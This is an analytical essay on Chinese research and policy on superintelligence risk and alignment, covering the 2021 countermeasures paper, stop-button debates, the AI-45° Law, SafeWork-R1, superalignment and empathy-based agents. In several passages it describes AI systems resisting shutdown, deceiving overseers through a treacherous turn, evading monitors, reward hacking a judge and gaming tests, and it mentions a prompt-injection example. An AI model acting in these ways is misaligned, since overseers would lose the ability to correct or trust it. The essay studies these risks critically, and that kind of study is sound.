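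A superintelligence could be dangerous even if it were only indifferent to people, just as people who build a road over an anthill bear the ants no grudge. Land, energy and materials would probably help it achieve some unrelated goal, and people use all of these. Geoffrey Hinton, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point to Hejuan Zhao (2025) of the Chinese business outlet TMTPost, saying that an AI smarter than people "may not need us at all and may just take over". A machine that did not need people would have no practical reason to keep them, but it would not necessarily want to take over, so Hinton's warning also needs some assumption about its goals.

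Zeng's later statements are more careful. In the February 2026 interview in China Daily, he said that a superintelligence might turn out to be "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent", that this uncertainty was the cause for concern, and that its capabilities could amplify even minor deviations from human values into a catastrophe. On a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that there was neither scientific evidence nor a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. These statements are about what is not yet known, so they leave open the possibility of a solution, which Zeng has spent much of his career looking for.

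An essay from CISS, Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, makes an objection that applies to this whole line of thought. It argues that AI safety experts reason backwards, because they "construct risk narratives first, then deduce technical threats". On this view, computer scientists who warn of technical catastrophe also make their own profession more important, and whoever defines the risk gains power over later technology and rules.

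The warning is fair for images such as the ants, which shape what an audience fears before anyone has examined a mechanism. But a claim can serve its author's interests and still be true, so the essay's objection does not show that any of the four premises is false. The same objection applies equally to companies that describe the risks as small.

### The 2021 countermeasures paper

Six years after the super brain article, Huang co-wrote a paper on how people should respond to the danger. The journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering published it as part of an academy-funded consulting project on AI security and independent development. It went online on 1 June 2021, according to the English page for Liu and colleagues. The researchers wrote that Chinese academics and companies focused on developing AI and rarely paid attention to AGI safety, and that China lagged behind in this area.

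They define AGI as a single system that can handle many kinds of intelligent behaviour, whereas narrow AI needs a new system for each kind. They think that better algorithms alone will not produce AGI and that brain-like hardware is the likely route. They group the dangers into three categories.

- **Uninterpretable models.** If a brain-like machine diagnoses a patient, doctors can estimate its reliability only from statistics, because they don't know which of the patient's features led to the diagnosis. They also can't tell whether some hidden disturbance has affected the result, and an attacker might exploit this.
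- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** Liu and colleagues cite a European rocket launch that failed because a number was too large for the hardware to store, and the "flash crash" on Wall Street, which they blame on faulty assumptions in software. They also expect hackers to attack AGI once it is in wide use.
- **Uncontrollable autonomous consciousness.** People can control the first version of a self-developing system, but the system may then design its own rules of evolution far more efficiently than people could, and improve itself until they can no longer understand it.

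The rocket and the stock market crash involved ordinary software with no real intelligence, so they show that complex systems fail, not that a more intelligent system would escape control. The passage on consciousness comes closer to showing this, but its argument depends entirely on self-improvement. A machine without consciousness could rewrite its own rules just as fast. The only thing the researchers say consciousness would add is a dispute over whether the machine is legally a person or property.

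They assess the risk by looking at an AGI's capability, motivation and behaviour. For capability, they borrow the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human abilities as a landscape of hills and valleys, with computers as a rising sea. The critical point comes when the water reaches the ability to design AI. For motivation, they describe the treacherous turn. For behaviour, they compare people and an AGI to a principal and an agent, such as an employer and an employee, except that the AGI devises its own strategies from its own knowledge. They conclude that people could not infer an AGI's later reliability from its early behaviour.

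They propose three strategies for the research stage. The first is to improve the theory behind AI and make models interpretable, using neuroscience, mathematics and "meta-learning" (training a system to learn new tasks from its experience with earlier ones). The second is to strictly control an AGI's basic values. Because source code is too complex to inspect for values, explicit rules would block wrong actions one at a time. Monitoring software would also look for suspicious sequences of actions and interrupt the system from outside.

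The remaining strategy is to standardise models, training methods, data sets and safety measures. Much of this has little to do with safety. The researchers want standard components and training methods largely so that chips can run them faster, and they cite Nvidia's software for speeding up a common image-processing operation as an example. Only the call for safety standards covering design, training and operation directly addresses the dangers they described, and they do not say what any standard should require.

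For the stage when AGI is in use, they turn to Bostrom's ways of choosing a machine's motives. Developers could state the motives directly, limit the machine's ambitions, start from an agent with good motives and enhance it, or give it a procedure for working out the right standards. The researchers point out that enhancement might corrupt the original motives. They would then "load" human values into the machine, so that people need not foresee every situation.

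Several of their proposals conflict with things they write elsewhere in the same paper:

| Proposal | Conflicting statement |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms could give AGI human values | The process that gave people their values suits the human brain, so it could work only in an emulation of a whole brain |
| Explicit rules should limit what AGI can do | Detailed rules for very varied situations are unlikely to succeed the first time |
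| Monitors should judge AGI's behaviour and interrupt it | Early behaviour is no guide to later reliability |
| Meta-learning should let AGI develop "autonomous consciousness", as people do | Autonomous consciousness that people cannot control is a main source of danger |

The contradiction about evolutionary algorithms is the most damaging, because it concerns the step that is supposed to make a superintelligence safe. Such an algorithm generates candidate rules at random, scores them, discards the worst and repeats. Liu and colleagues call this a feasible way to load values and add that reinforcement learning could help an agent accumulate them. In the next paragraph they say that human values evolved over a very long time, in a process that is extremely hard to reproduce. They also say that the mechanism applies only to whole-brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a brain that would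 need advances in scanning and computing. The Logogram writer finds the passage more like a ramble of related thoughts than a serious research proposal.

On a charitable reading, ordinary software might be able to evolve a set of abstract rules even if it could not recreate the way a human child acquires values. The researchers never draw this distinction, perhaps because they were compressing Bostrom's much longer discussion. Even with this distinction, their proposal would face a bigger obstacle, because an evolutionary algorithm needs a function that scores each candidate, and here the function would have to score how well a rule matched human values. Anyone who could write that function would already have solved most of the problem.

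The conflict over monitoring is milder. It is reasonable to distrust tests before release and still want a monitor, because the tests are meant to predict what a system will do, while a monitor only has to catch what it is doing at the moment. But a system capable of the treacherous turn would presumably know about the monitor too. Blocking wrong actions one at a time also misses plans in which each action is harmless on its own.

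The conflict over consciousness may be mostly about vocabulary. The Logogram writer suggests that "consciousness" in the passage on meta-learning means something like the mental structure that lets people learn quickly from few examples, and elsewhere means a capacity for evading control. If so, the researchers hoped to build the useful ability without the dangerous one, but they offered no way to separate them.

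Despite its muddles, the paper shows that Huang, Gao and their co-authors had absorbed Bostrom's case for alarm by 2021 and presented it to engineers and policy advisers. They conclude that if AI reaches an "intelligence explosion", in which it rapidly improves itself, the default outcome is certain disaster. They want a controlled explosion, with initial conditions that keep the results within limits people can accept, and do not conclude that people should stop. The four-premise argument raises the question of whether anyone could choose those conditions, and the paper gives little reason to be confident that they could.

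### Cutting the power

At the Security Council briefing where Zeng spoke, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI. This is an obvious reply to the argument, because a machine needs electricity however intelligent it is, and people control the power stations.

The reply is good enough for many systems. If a model runs in one data centre and cannot copy itself elsewhere, its operators can switch it off when it does something alarming, however intelligent it is. The reply also shows that intelligence is different from power, as Weibing Wang's list of conditions implies. A brilliant machine could do little without access to networks, money or people willing to help it.

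The stop button becomes less useful as any of those circumstances change. A system with copies in many places, some belonging to other companies or governments, has no single switch. A hospital network or bank that depends on an AI system may find it too disruptive to turn off on suspicion alone. Being switched off would hinder a system in pursuing almost any goal, so a capable one might try to prevent it even without an instinct for survival.

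People have also lost control of machines far less intelligent than themselves. Liu and colleagues mention a fault in an airliner's automatic flight system that led to a major accident because the crew could not switch back to manual control. The system was not resisting the pilots, but they could not understand the fault and override it in time. Operators might have even less time to override a machine that planned ahead.

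Deception is the greatest difficulty, because operators press a stop button only when they see a reason to, and a deceptive system could behave well until it was no longer easy to switch off. Operators could still be safe if they were willing to shut the system down at an agreed level of capability, before it had done anything wrong. That would require a rule about when to stop, which the Chinese principles documents of 2017 to 2021 did not contain.

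## What Chinese researchers mean by alignment

A rule about when to stop would matter less if developers could align a superintelligence by giving it goals that people share. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a long survey led from Peking University, describes what it takes for AI systems to "behave in line with human intentions and values". It focuses more on a system's objectives than on its capabilities. Its authors include Gao Wen, who also co-wrote the 2021 countermeasures paper, and researchers at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon.

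### Four objectives and a cycle

Ji and colleagues divide alignment into four objectives: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality, or RICE. For example, an AI system that decides on loans for a bank is robust if it still works when an applicant hides the words "approve this loan" in the application form. It is interpretable if the bank can find out why it turned someone down, and controllable if staff can overrule it or switch it off without it resisting. It meets the ethical objective if it does not mark people down for their sex or ethnic group.

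The objectives can conflict, and Ji and colleagues list them in no particular order. If the bank's manager told the system to reject everyone from one province, controllability would require it to obey, but ethicality would require it to refuse.

Ji and colleagues also divide the work into "forward alignment", which means training a system to meet a set of requirements, and "backward alignment", which means checking whether it does and making rules for its use. They cite an experiment with a video game called CoinRun that shows why developers need both. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin at the end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. The training had correctly rewarded collecting the coin, but the coin had always been at the end of the level, so the agent could not learn which of the two mattered.

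Moving the coin was part of backward alignment. Retraining the agent with coins in many different places would be forward alignment, and another test would follow. Ji and colleagues want developers to repeat this cycle until a system is aligned enough.

The cycle depends on failures showing up in tests. Ji and colleagues mention simulated organisms that evolved to recognize when they were being tested and reproduced more slowly during the test. These organisms were far simpler than any language model, so a system evidently needs very little intelligence to pass a test for the wrong reason.

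### The AI-45° Law

Zhou Bowen complains that safety work of every kind lags behind capability. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, a position paper Zhou co-wrote, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) call the result "crippled AI", meaning powerful but fragile systems whose developers add safety measures only after finding faults. The AI-45° Law they propose is a target for safety to improve at the same rate as capability, and they think the industry falls far short of it.

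The name comes from a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. If both run from 0 to 100, a line rising from the corner at 45 degrees passes through every point where the two scores are equal. For example, a laboratory's first model might score 40 on both, which puts it on the line. Its second might score 60 for capability and 45 for safety, which is 15 points below the line. If its third scores 80 and 50, the laboratory would have to add 30 points of safety, without adding any capability, to return to the line.

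Yang and colleagues mark two danger zones below the line. A "yellow line" is an early warning that should trigger stricter testing, and a "red line" marks risks of irreversible catastrophe. Yang and colleagues give no numbers for either, but if, for illustration, the yellow line were a gap of 10 points and the red line a gap of 25, the second model would need much more testing and the laboratory should never have built the third.

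Without agreed numbers, a developer can satisfy the law by choosing which tests it uses. If the laboratory replaced its safety test with an easier one on which the third model scored 80, the model would be back on the line but no safer than before.

It is also doubtful that safety should rise in proportion to capability. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous help in 1 per cent of attempts to misuse it, and a new version can do ten times as much damage each time. To keep the expected harm constant, the failure rate must fall to 0.1 per cent. That tenfold reduction would raise a safety score out of 100 only from 99 to 99.9, which would hardly be visible on the graph.

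The law is still useful for expressing a complaint about priorities, but it limits safety as well as capability. *R²AI* (2025), a follow-up by Zhou, Sun, Wang and colleagues, says that rising above the line "may unnecessarily stall innovation". Someone who thinks superintelligence could end humanity would presumably accept much slower innovation to reduce that risk.

### The Causal Ladder

Yang and colleagues want to reach the line using a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", which they adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels.

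| Layer | Pearl's rung | Question | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate alignment | Association | What is it? | Supervised fine-tuning (training on good example answers); machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data) |
| Intervenable | Intervention | What will happen if we change something? | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers; mechanistic interpretability (studying and altering a model's inner workings) |
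| Reflectable | Counterfactual | What would have happened otherwise? | Reflection on values; world models, which predict the effects of actions |

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products to mix. With approximate alignment, the chatbot gives a warning because its training examples contained similar warnings. In the intervenable layer, people correct its answers, or engineers alter the internal features that produced a bad one. In the reflectable layer, the chatbot itself considers what would happen if the person followed its advice, and changes the advice if necessary.

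Yang and colleagues expect systems to rely more on reflection as they pass through five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. They put Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen at perception, the lowest level, and an early version of OpenAI's o1 at reasoning.

Logogram objects that some techniques are on the wrong rung. Machine unlearning is at the bottom and RLHF in the middle, although both often work by training a model out of unwanted behaviour. Unlearning uses a fixed set of data, whereas in RLHF the model tries out answers and people react to them, which is closer to what Pearl means by intervention. That difference could justify the arrangement, except that Yang and colleagues count direct preference optimisation (DPO) as a kind of RLHF. DPO learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers, so by the same reasoning it belongs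 at the bottom.

The criticism is therefore right, and Zhou's group seems to have accepted it. Sun and colleagues extend the ladder to five levels and put RLHF, DPO and supervised fine-tuning together on the lowest. But they also put "activation steering" there, even though it changes a model's internal signals directly and looks like a clear case of intervention.

Misplaced techniques matter more in a ladder than in a list of research topics, because a ladder implies that the higher rungs provide something the lower ones cannot. In Pearl's original ladder, for example, knowing that two things go together does not tell you what happens if you change one of them. Yang and colleagues do not show that reflection gives a kind of safety that feedback cannot, and they leave testing the framework to future work. Logogram adds that some entries, such as mechanistic interpretability, are research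 goals, not mature tools.

### SafeWork-R1

Zhou says that developers should move from "making AI safe" to "making safe AI". Sun and colleagues explain that making AI safe means improving a model after developing it, with feedback training, simulated attacks and filters. Making safe AI means designing a system to be safe from the start, for example with mathematical guarantees or by following Bengio's "scientist AI" proposal. Zhou pursues this mainly through a line of research called SafeWork. The laboratory presented the key SafeWork model in *SafeWork-R1* (2025), a technical report with Zhou as scientific director.

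The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an existing Alibaba model that handles text and images, and trained it further in four stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on long worked examples of reasoning, many of them from more capable models.
2. They used reinforcement learning to improve its general abilities, and then its safety, values and general abilities together. They chose this order because models tend to forget safety training when harder tasks follow it.
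3. They rewarded shorter reasoning, having noticed that reasoning models often think through harmful material before giving a safe answer.
4. They trained it to search for information and say how confident it was.

Much of the reward came from three "verifiers", separate models that score answers for safety, values and knowledge. The knowledge verifier marks down correct answers that look like lucky guesses.

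The table compares SafeWork-R1 with the model it started from and with the best-scoring American model in each of the laboratory's comparisons. Scores are percentages, and the moral reasoning row averages the three tasks of a benchmark called M³oralBench.

| Test | Original model | SafeWork-R1 | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, average of four tests | 63.4 | 89.2 | 84.1 (GPT-4.1) |
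| FLAMES, a Chinese-language test of values | 39.1 | 65.3 | 38.1 (Claude Opus 4) |
| Moral reasoning | 60.7 | 64.5 | 74.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Harmless responses to multi-turn attacks | 60.6 | 90.2 | 81.0 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Confident wrong answers when searching (lower is better) | 43 | 8 | 26 (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| General ability, average of five tests | 61.2 | 68.9 | 84.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
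| IF-Eval, a test of following instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 | Not reported |

The safety gains are large, and the model still accepted 99.2 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The fall in confident wrong answers may be the most useful result for ordinary users. But the researchers describe the loss of 11.4 points on IF-Eval as "no significant drop", which is hard to accept. The loss matters because following instructions is close to the centre of what Ji and colleagues mean by alignment.

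The results on attacks are weaker than they look, because the laboratory judged them with its own safety verifier, which had also supplied rewards during training. Ji and colleagues describe reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well on a measure instead of doing what the measure is meant to capture. A model trained against a judge may have learned that judge's blind spots. The Shanghai researchers found some evidence of this kind of problem when they read a sample of the conversations themselves. Some of SafeWork-R1's answers contained harmful content that the verifier's scores did not reflect, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation of their method.

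They also claim that safety has become part of how the model thinks. Their evidence is that its internal state moves sharply towards that of a safe answer at certain words, such as "remember" and "avoid", which they call safety "aha moments". But a model about to write a cautious sentence would show the same pattern whether or not it had any general concern for safety. In a separate experiment, they added an outside scoring system that chose among possible continuations as the model wrote, and the model's safety score rose from 77.1 to 93.8. If safety had become part of how the model thinks, the outside system should not have helped so much.

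By Sun and colleagues' definition, SafeWork-R1 is an example of making AI safe. The researchers took a finished model and improved it with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Logogram sees no obvious fundamental difference between this and the usual way of training leading models. The best counterargument is that reinforcement learning now produces much of a model's ability as well as its behavior, so training both together is part of building the model. SafeWork-R1 shows that safety and general ability can improve together under such training, but not that the resulting model is safe by design.

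The R²AI proposal is closer to what Zhou describes. Sun and colleagues compare safety to an immune system that keeps adapting to new threats. Developers would verify that a system was within a safety margin, then repeatedly upgrade it under simulated attack, keeping each upgrade within the margin. If something crossed a red line, they would halt and rebuild from a verified version.

The reasoning works like mathematical induction. If the first version is safe and every upgrade preserves safety, then every later version is safe. But nobody can yet verify a frontier model in this way, and small doubts about each step add up. If each upgrade had a 99 per cent chance of preserving safety, the chance that 50 upgrades all did so would be about 61 per cent.

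Sun and colleagues also want AI systems to form their own goals under supervision, and they reject the "tool AI" approach of suppressing such goals. They think that goals developed this way would make a system's behaviour more consistent in new situations. They also cite a hypothesis that risk is most acute when a system combines intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own. If the supervision failed, the system they propose would have all three.

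The laboratory has also worked on the checking half of the cycle. It and Concordia AI published version 2.0 of a risk management framework for frontier models on 19 July 2026, according to the references in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

### Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors

The people who trained SafeWork-R1 could judge whether an answer was harmful at least as well as the model could. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens when a model is more capable than the people training it. The lead author is Huang Minlie of Tsinghua, not Huang Tiejun.

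They begin with the standard formula for RLHF, in which developers adjust a model to maximise

average r(x, y) − β × D(new model, fine-tuned model)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and r is the score a reward model gives the answer. D measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving away. Developers normally train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Huang and colleagues point out that the method assumes these choices are reliable. Once a task is too hard for experts to judge, or the model is better at it than they are, the choices contain errors, and the model learns from them.

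They therefore define superalignment as learning from "noisy-labeled data" in a scalable way when the model is stronger than human experts. This is much narrower than making a superintelligence safe, but a laboratory can work on it now.

Collecting more labels does not always correct "noisy" human judgments, though. Suppose that 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of picking the better of two answers, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, so collecting more labels works. But if the worse answer is more persuasive, and each person has only a 40 per cent chance of picking the better one, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time, and more labels will make the result worse. A model that knows more than its judges is likely to cause errors of this second kind, especially if it is rewarded for persuading them.

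Huang and colleagues divide the work into three research problems. One is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. OpenAI tried this by having a GPT-2-level model supervise GPT-4 on language tasks, and the trained model performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. This is encouraging because the model outperformed its supervisor, but the experiment measured ability, and a model could recover its full ability from a weak supervisor without acquiring the supervisor's values.

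The next problem is scalable oversight, which means giving reliable feedback on work that people cannot easily judge. Supervisors might break a task into smaller parts that they can check, use AI systems to criticise answers according to principles people have written, or have two AI systems debate while a person decides. The remaining problem is evaluation, because fixed tests leak into training data and make later models look better than they are. Huang and colleagues therefore want tests that change and search for weaknesses automatically.

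Their proposed framework has three parts. An attacker writes prompts intended to make the model fail, a learner (the model itself) tries to improve, and a critic explains what is wrong with its answers. People would supervise only a small proportion of cases.

SafeWork-R1 already contains a modest version of the critic, in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one. Its safety verifier has about 7 billion parameters and judged a model about ten times that size. The verifier was right about 86 per cent of the time on the laboratory's own test set, more often than any of the larger models in the comparison. The researchers found the harmful answers it missed only because they could recognise harm when they read it. They might not be able to do that with a superhuman model, so somebody would have to establish that the critic was trustworthy before relying on it, which raises the original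 problem again.

### Whose values?

All of these methods require someone to decide which answers are good. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that "human" in "human values" can mean anything from one person to all of humanity. They doubt that a single consistent set of human values exists, but they think some values recur across cultures. They cite the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who surveyed 20 countries and identified ten values as universal, but they warn that such studies reflect the period in which they were done.

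Aligning a system with even one person is complicated, because it could follow that person's literal instructions, underlying wishes or past behaviour. Aligning it with humanity also requires combining the wishes of people who disagree. Ji and colleagues note that a single reward model may be unable to represent a diverse society.

The Chinese government's 2023 rules on generative AI also require services for the public to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, harmony, patriotism and the rule of law. The rules prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system.

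Suppose a user in China asks a chatbot to write the most persuasive social media post it can arguing that voters should elect the country's president directly, and to leave out the drawbacks.

A chatbot aligned only with the user would write the post as requested. One aligned with humanity would also have to consider the readers. People around the world disagree about how to choose a head of state, but many would object to misleading the public, so the chatbot might write the argument and insist on mentioning the main drawbacks. A chatbot that followed the Chinese rules would probably decline, or explain the official case for the existing system, in which the National People's Congress elects the president.

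It would not help the user to reply that "democracy" is on the list of core socialist values, because the party decides what the word means there. What the values mean in practice therefore depends much more on who has the power to interpret them than on their names. The same is true of "humanity's values", except that nobody has a recognised right to interpret those.

The Shanghai researchers did not have to choose openly between these answers. They worked with experts in the humanities and social sciences to list value-related topics, then used an American model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write scenarios in which values conflict. They used these scenarios to train their own model. When volunteers talked to the finished model, the topics under "values" were care, fairness, loyalty, freedom and authority, none of which is specific to China.

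Their results suggest that the choice of test matters. SafeWork-R1 beat all four American models by more than 25 points on FLAMES but scored below all of them on the average of the M³oralBench tasks. At least two of the people who built FLAMES also worked on SafeWork-R1. We can't tell from the scores whether the model has better values or has learned what one group of researchers in Shanghai regards as a harmless answer in Chinese.

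Zeng Yi has proposed "co-alignment", in which people and AI adapt their values to each other. The answer to whose values AI should follow would then depend partly on what values they develop in the future. For current products, companies can avoid the question by treating countries differently, for example by putting filters on the service they run in China but not on the same model abroad. That would not work for a superintelligence whose decisions affected people in every country.

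## Whether a self-aware, empathetic AI would be safer

The training methods of Zhou Bowen's laboratory depend on people, or models that people trust, to judge a system's answers. Zeng Yi thinks that a superintelligence would also have to care about people of its own accord, and he wants to start by giving AI a sense of self. Zhou Zhihua and Zhang Bo think people should avoid building a machine with a mind of its own.

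Part of this disagreement is about words, because Chinese writers use "consciousness" and "self-awareness" for at least four different properties. A machine could have some of these without the others.

| Property | Meaning | Example: a hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective experience | Being the system feels like something | Bumping into a door hurts |
| A model of oneself | The system represents its own body, abilities and situation | It knows which arm in the mirror is its own and when its battery will run out |
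| Independent goals | The system has aims that nobody gave it | It tries to stay in service after the hospital decides to replace it |
| Feeling for others | The distress of others moves the system to help | It abandons a delivery to help a patient who has fallen |

In an introductory essay on machine consciousness, Lin Zuoquan (2025), a professor at Peking University, distinguishes awareness, such as noticing that you are thinking, from the private quality of an experience, such as the sourness of a lemon. He writes that definitions of consciousness usually combine the two. A robot could pass any test of awareness without experiencing any taste.

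Having goals is different from being sentient. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), researchers described autonomy to volunteers as independence, self-direction and inner goals, and separately measured how sentient the volunteers thought an imaginary AI assistant was.

"Feeling for others" could also mean only showing sympathy. Gu (2025) reports that psychologists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences think people will respond with empathy when AI expresses it, and that this could help people and AI live in harmony. But a chatbot can express sympathy and then do nothing, so what matters for safety is whether another's distress changes what the system does.

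### Zeng's argument from self to altruism

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, argue that outside supervision can only teach a system to obey signals it does not understand, so it will fail in situations its supervisors did not foresee. They want to add an inner source of good behaviour, which they would develop in four steps:

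1. The system acquires a self. It perceives its own body, remembers what has happened to it, recognises the effects of its actions and knows what it can do.
2. It learns to tell itself from others, and uses its own experience to infer what they think and feel. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind.
3. It shares their feelings, so that another's distress affects it like its own. Zeng calls this "self-other resonance".
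4. It acts to relieve the distress without instructions, and gradually develops moral intuitions and moral reasoning.

Zeng and colleagues draw part of their case for starting with a self from Wang Yangming, a Confucian thinker of the Ming dynasty. He taught that the mind in itself has neither good nor evil, and that both appear once intentions form. They think an untrained AI also starts with neither, and that human data puts both into it. Developers then use feedback training to try to teach it the difference. Zeng and colleagues don't think an AI can know the difference without understanding, understand without thinking, or think without a self.

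They base the link between thinking and a self on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". But Descartes was explaining what a thinker can be certain of, and his argument doesn't show that engineers must build a sense of self into a machine before it can think.

Their argument from evolution is better. Following the philosopher Patricia Churchland, they trace morality to the care that mammals give their offspring, which spread over time to mates, kin and larger groups. This shows that feeling for others can grow into morality in animals with a sense of self. But evolution also gave those animals jealousy and hostility to strangers, so a machine that developed the same way might acquire them too.

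Zeng's group has studied most of the steps separately. In his talk *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, Zeng listed a robot that recognised itself in a mirror (2017), a model of theory of mind (2020), a robot model of pain (2022) and a model that reproduces the rubber hand illusion (2023), in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own.

The step from having a self to having a theory of mind looks less secure than it did in 2017, because language models can now reason about what people believe with little of the bodily self that Zeng describes. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that strengthening a pattern linked to consciousness in a model's internal signals led the model to attribute more of a mind to itself and to other things. Ordinary safety training works against such claims, but the model's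 social reasoning is largely independent of them. A model that claims to be conscious may not be, but the result suggests that understanding others does not require a self-image.

The step from understanding others to sharing their distress is the weakest in the argument, because a swindler can understand his victims well without feeling for them. Zeng and colleagues concede that a system could use theory of mind to deceive and manipulate people to escape oversight, and that language models can already induce false beliefs in others. They propose keeping real-time human oversight and fixed red lines alongside the inner motives.

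The scientists propose giving AI inner motives because people may be unable to oversee a superintelligence, but their approach still needs oversight to ensure that the system uses its insight kindly. Their answer is to instil empathy early, while people can still control AI, much as parents teach a child. That could work if a system keeps its early character as its abilities grow, but people who worry about a treacherous turn doubt that it would.

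Evidence on whether people need empathy to act morally is mixed. *Not just for therapy chatbots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2012 analysis of brain-imaging studies, which found that moral judgement resembles theory of mind more closely than it resembles shared feeling. The essay also reports that people who make great sacrifices for strangers, such as donating a kidney, tend to show more empathic concern. Perhaps people can judge what is right without much feeling, but need the feeling to make great sacrifices. If machines were similar, Zeng would be right that reasoning alone is not enough.

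### Experiments with empathetic agents

Zeng's group has tested the later steps in simulations. In *AI with Cognitive Empathy for Reducing Safety Risks of Others* (2022), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, an agent used theory of mind to help other agents avoid danger. In two later studies, helping others conflicted with the agent's own task.

*Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent controlled by a small network of 16,000 parameters, with groups of simulated neurons for perception, movement and emotion. The agent first explores a grid alone. When it meets a danger, its "negative emotion" neurons fire and its colour changes from green to red, and the network learns to connect the two. When it later sees another agent turn red, its own emotion neurons fire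 too. This lowers its simulated dopamine, a reward signal, and it learns actions that raise the signal again.

The agent earns 10 points for reaching its own target and loses one for each step. It can also go to another square, which turns the other agent green. The researchers varied the first agent's empathy by suppressing some of its emotion neurons, and counted how often it helped in every ten rounds.

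- At 95 per cent empathy, it helped every time.
- At 70 per cent, it helped five to nine times.
- At 45 per cent, it helped three to six times.
- At 20 per cent or below, it never helped.

An agent with moderate empathy helped less often when the other agent's square was further away. Agents began to help when the empathy reward was worth about 9 points, compared with 10 for the task. At that level, empathy made up about 47 per cent of the combined reward.

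The group then tried a harder problem with three agents and ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift gives every agent 6 points, but the one that clears it loses 4, so each agent does best if another does the work. Agents with full empathy cleared 8.5 drifts on average. A standard learning program without empathy cleared 4.3, and one that modeled itself in the others' position cleared 4.6. Agents trained with a penalty for unequal rewards cleared 6.2, and agents that shared their rewards cleared 6.7.

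These results make the method look slightly better than it is. With empathy turned off, Zhao's agents cleared only 0.3 drifts, far fewer than the standard program, and they needed about 50 per cent empathy to match it. The agents that shared rewards, which had no self-other resonance, achieved nearly four-fifths of the best result.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the empathetic agent could be manipulated. In ten trials, another agent sometimes turned red when it was safe. The empathetic agent went to its aid 124 times when it needed help and 63 times when it didn't, and reached its own target in only four trials. When it also checked whether the other agent's surroundings were dangerous, it was no longer deceived and reached its target in all ten trials. The researchers acknowledge that the deception was crude and that a subtler one would be harder to counter.

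The researchers also tried the method on two small humanoid robots. When a person bent one robot's arm, the other called out "Stop it!" The researchers had fed the joint signals from the first robot's arm directly into the second robot's network, so it reacted without seeing the injury.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, based their grid on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for every step. It gets no reward for rescuing anyone and no penalty for breaking vats. If it walks into a vat, it is stuck until the round ends, which gives it an experience of being trapped.

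The agent also learns how well it could do under many imaginary goals, which the researchers generate at random. It uses these to estimate what each action would do to its own prospects and to those of the other person:

total reward = (task reward − α × damage + β × empathy) ÷ ((α + β) ÷ 2)

Damage is the average loss in the agent's own prospects, compared with doing nothing. Smashing a vat counts as damage because the agent can never again reach a situation where the vat is whole. Empathy is the average change in the other person's prospects, which the agent estimates as if it were in that person's position. The researchers choose the weights α and β.

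Suppose smashing a vat does 0.1 damage and frees a trapped person, whose prospects rise by 0.5, and both weights are 5. The total reward is (−0.01 − 0.5 + 2.5) ÷ 5, or about 0.4, so the agent learns to smash the vat. If the vat is empty, the reward is about −0.1, so the agent learns to go around it.

Tong and colleagues trained agents with each part of the formula switched on or off. The table shows the percentage of trapped people the agents rescued and, in the last row, the percentage of vats they left intact when nobody was inside.

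| Layout | Task reward only | With damage penalty | With empathy | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person close to the shortest route | 98.7 | 0.3 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Person off to the side | 0 | 0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Rescue without extra damage needs a detour | 3.5 | 0 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Empty vat on the route | 3.8 | 99.5 | 0.7 | 99.2 |

The top row shows the risk of judging motives from behaviour. An agent with no concern for others rescued nearly everyone because the vat was in its way. When a damage penalty was added, the agent learned only to avoid breaking things and instead left almost everyone trapped. This supports Zeng's claim that prohibitions alone are a poor substitute for concern.

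The experiments show that a simple mechanism can lead an agent to help others at a loss to itself, even when nobody directly rewards the help. They do not show that the help was spontaneous in any deep sense, because the researchers decided how much empathy counted. Zhao and colleagues amplified the empathy reward to put altruism first. When Tong and colleagues set both weights to 1, their agent sometimes smashed empty vats to save time.

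Neither group tested whether a self is necessary. They removed empathy from their agents but never compared an agent with a self-model to one that learned to help in some other way. There is no reason to suspect that either network has subjective experience. The "self" in these studies is a learned link between an agent's own states and what it observes, so the results support at most the self-model part of Zeng's argument.

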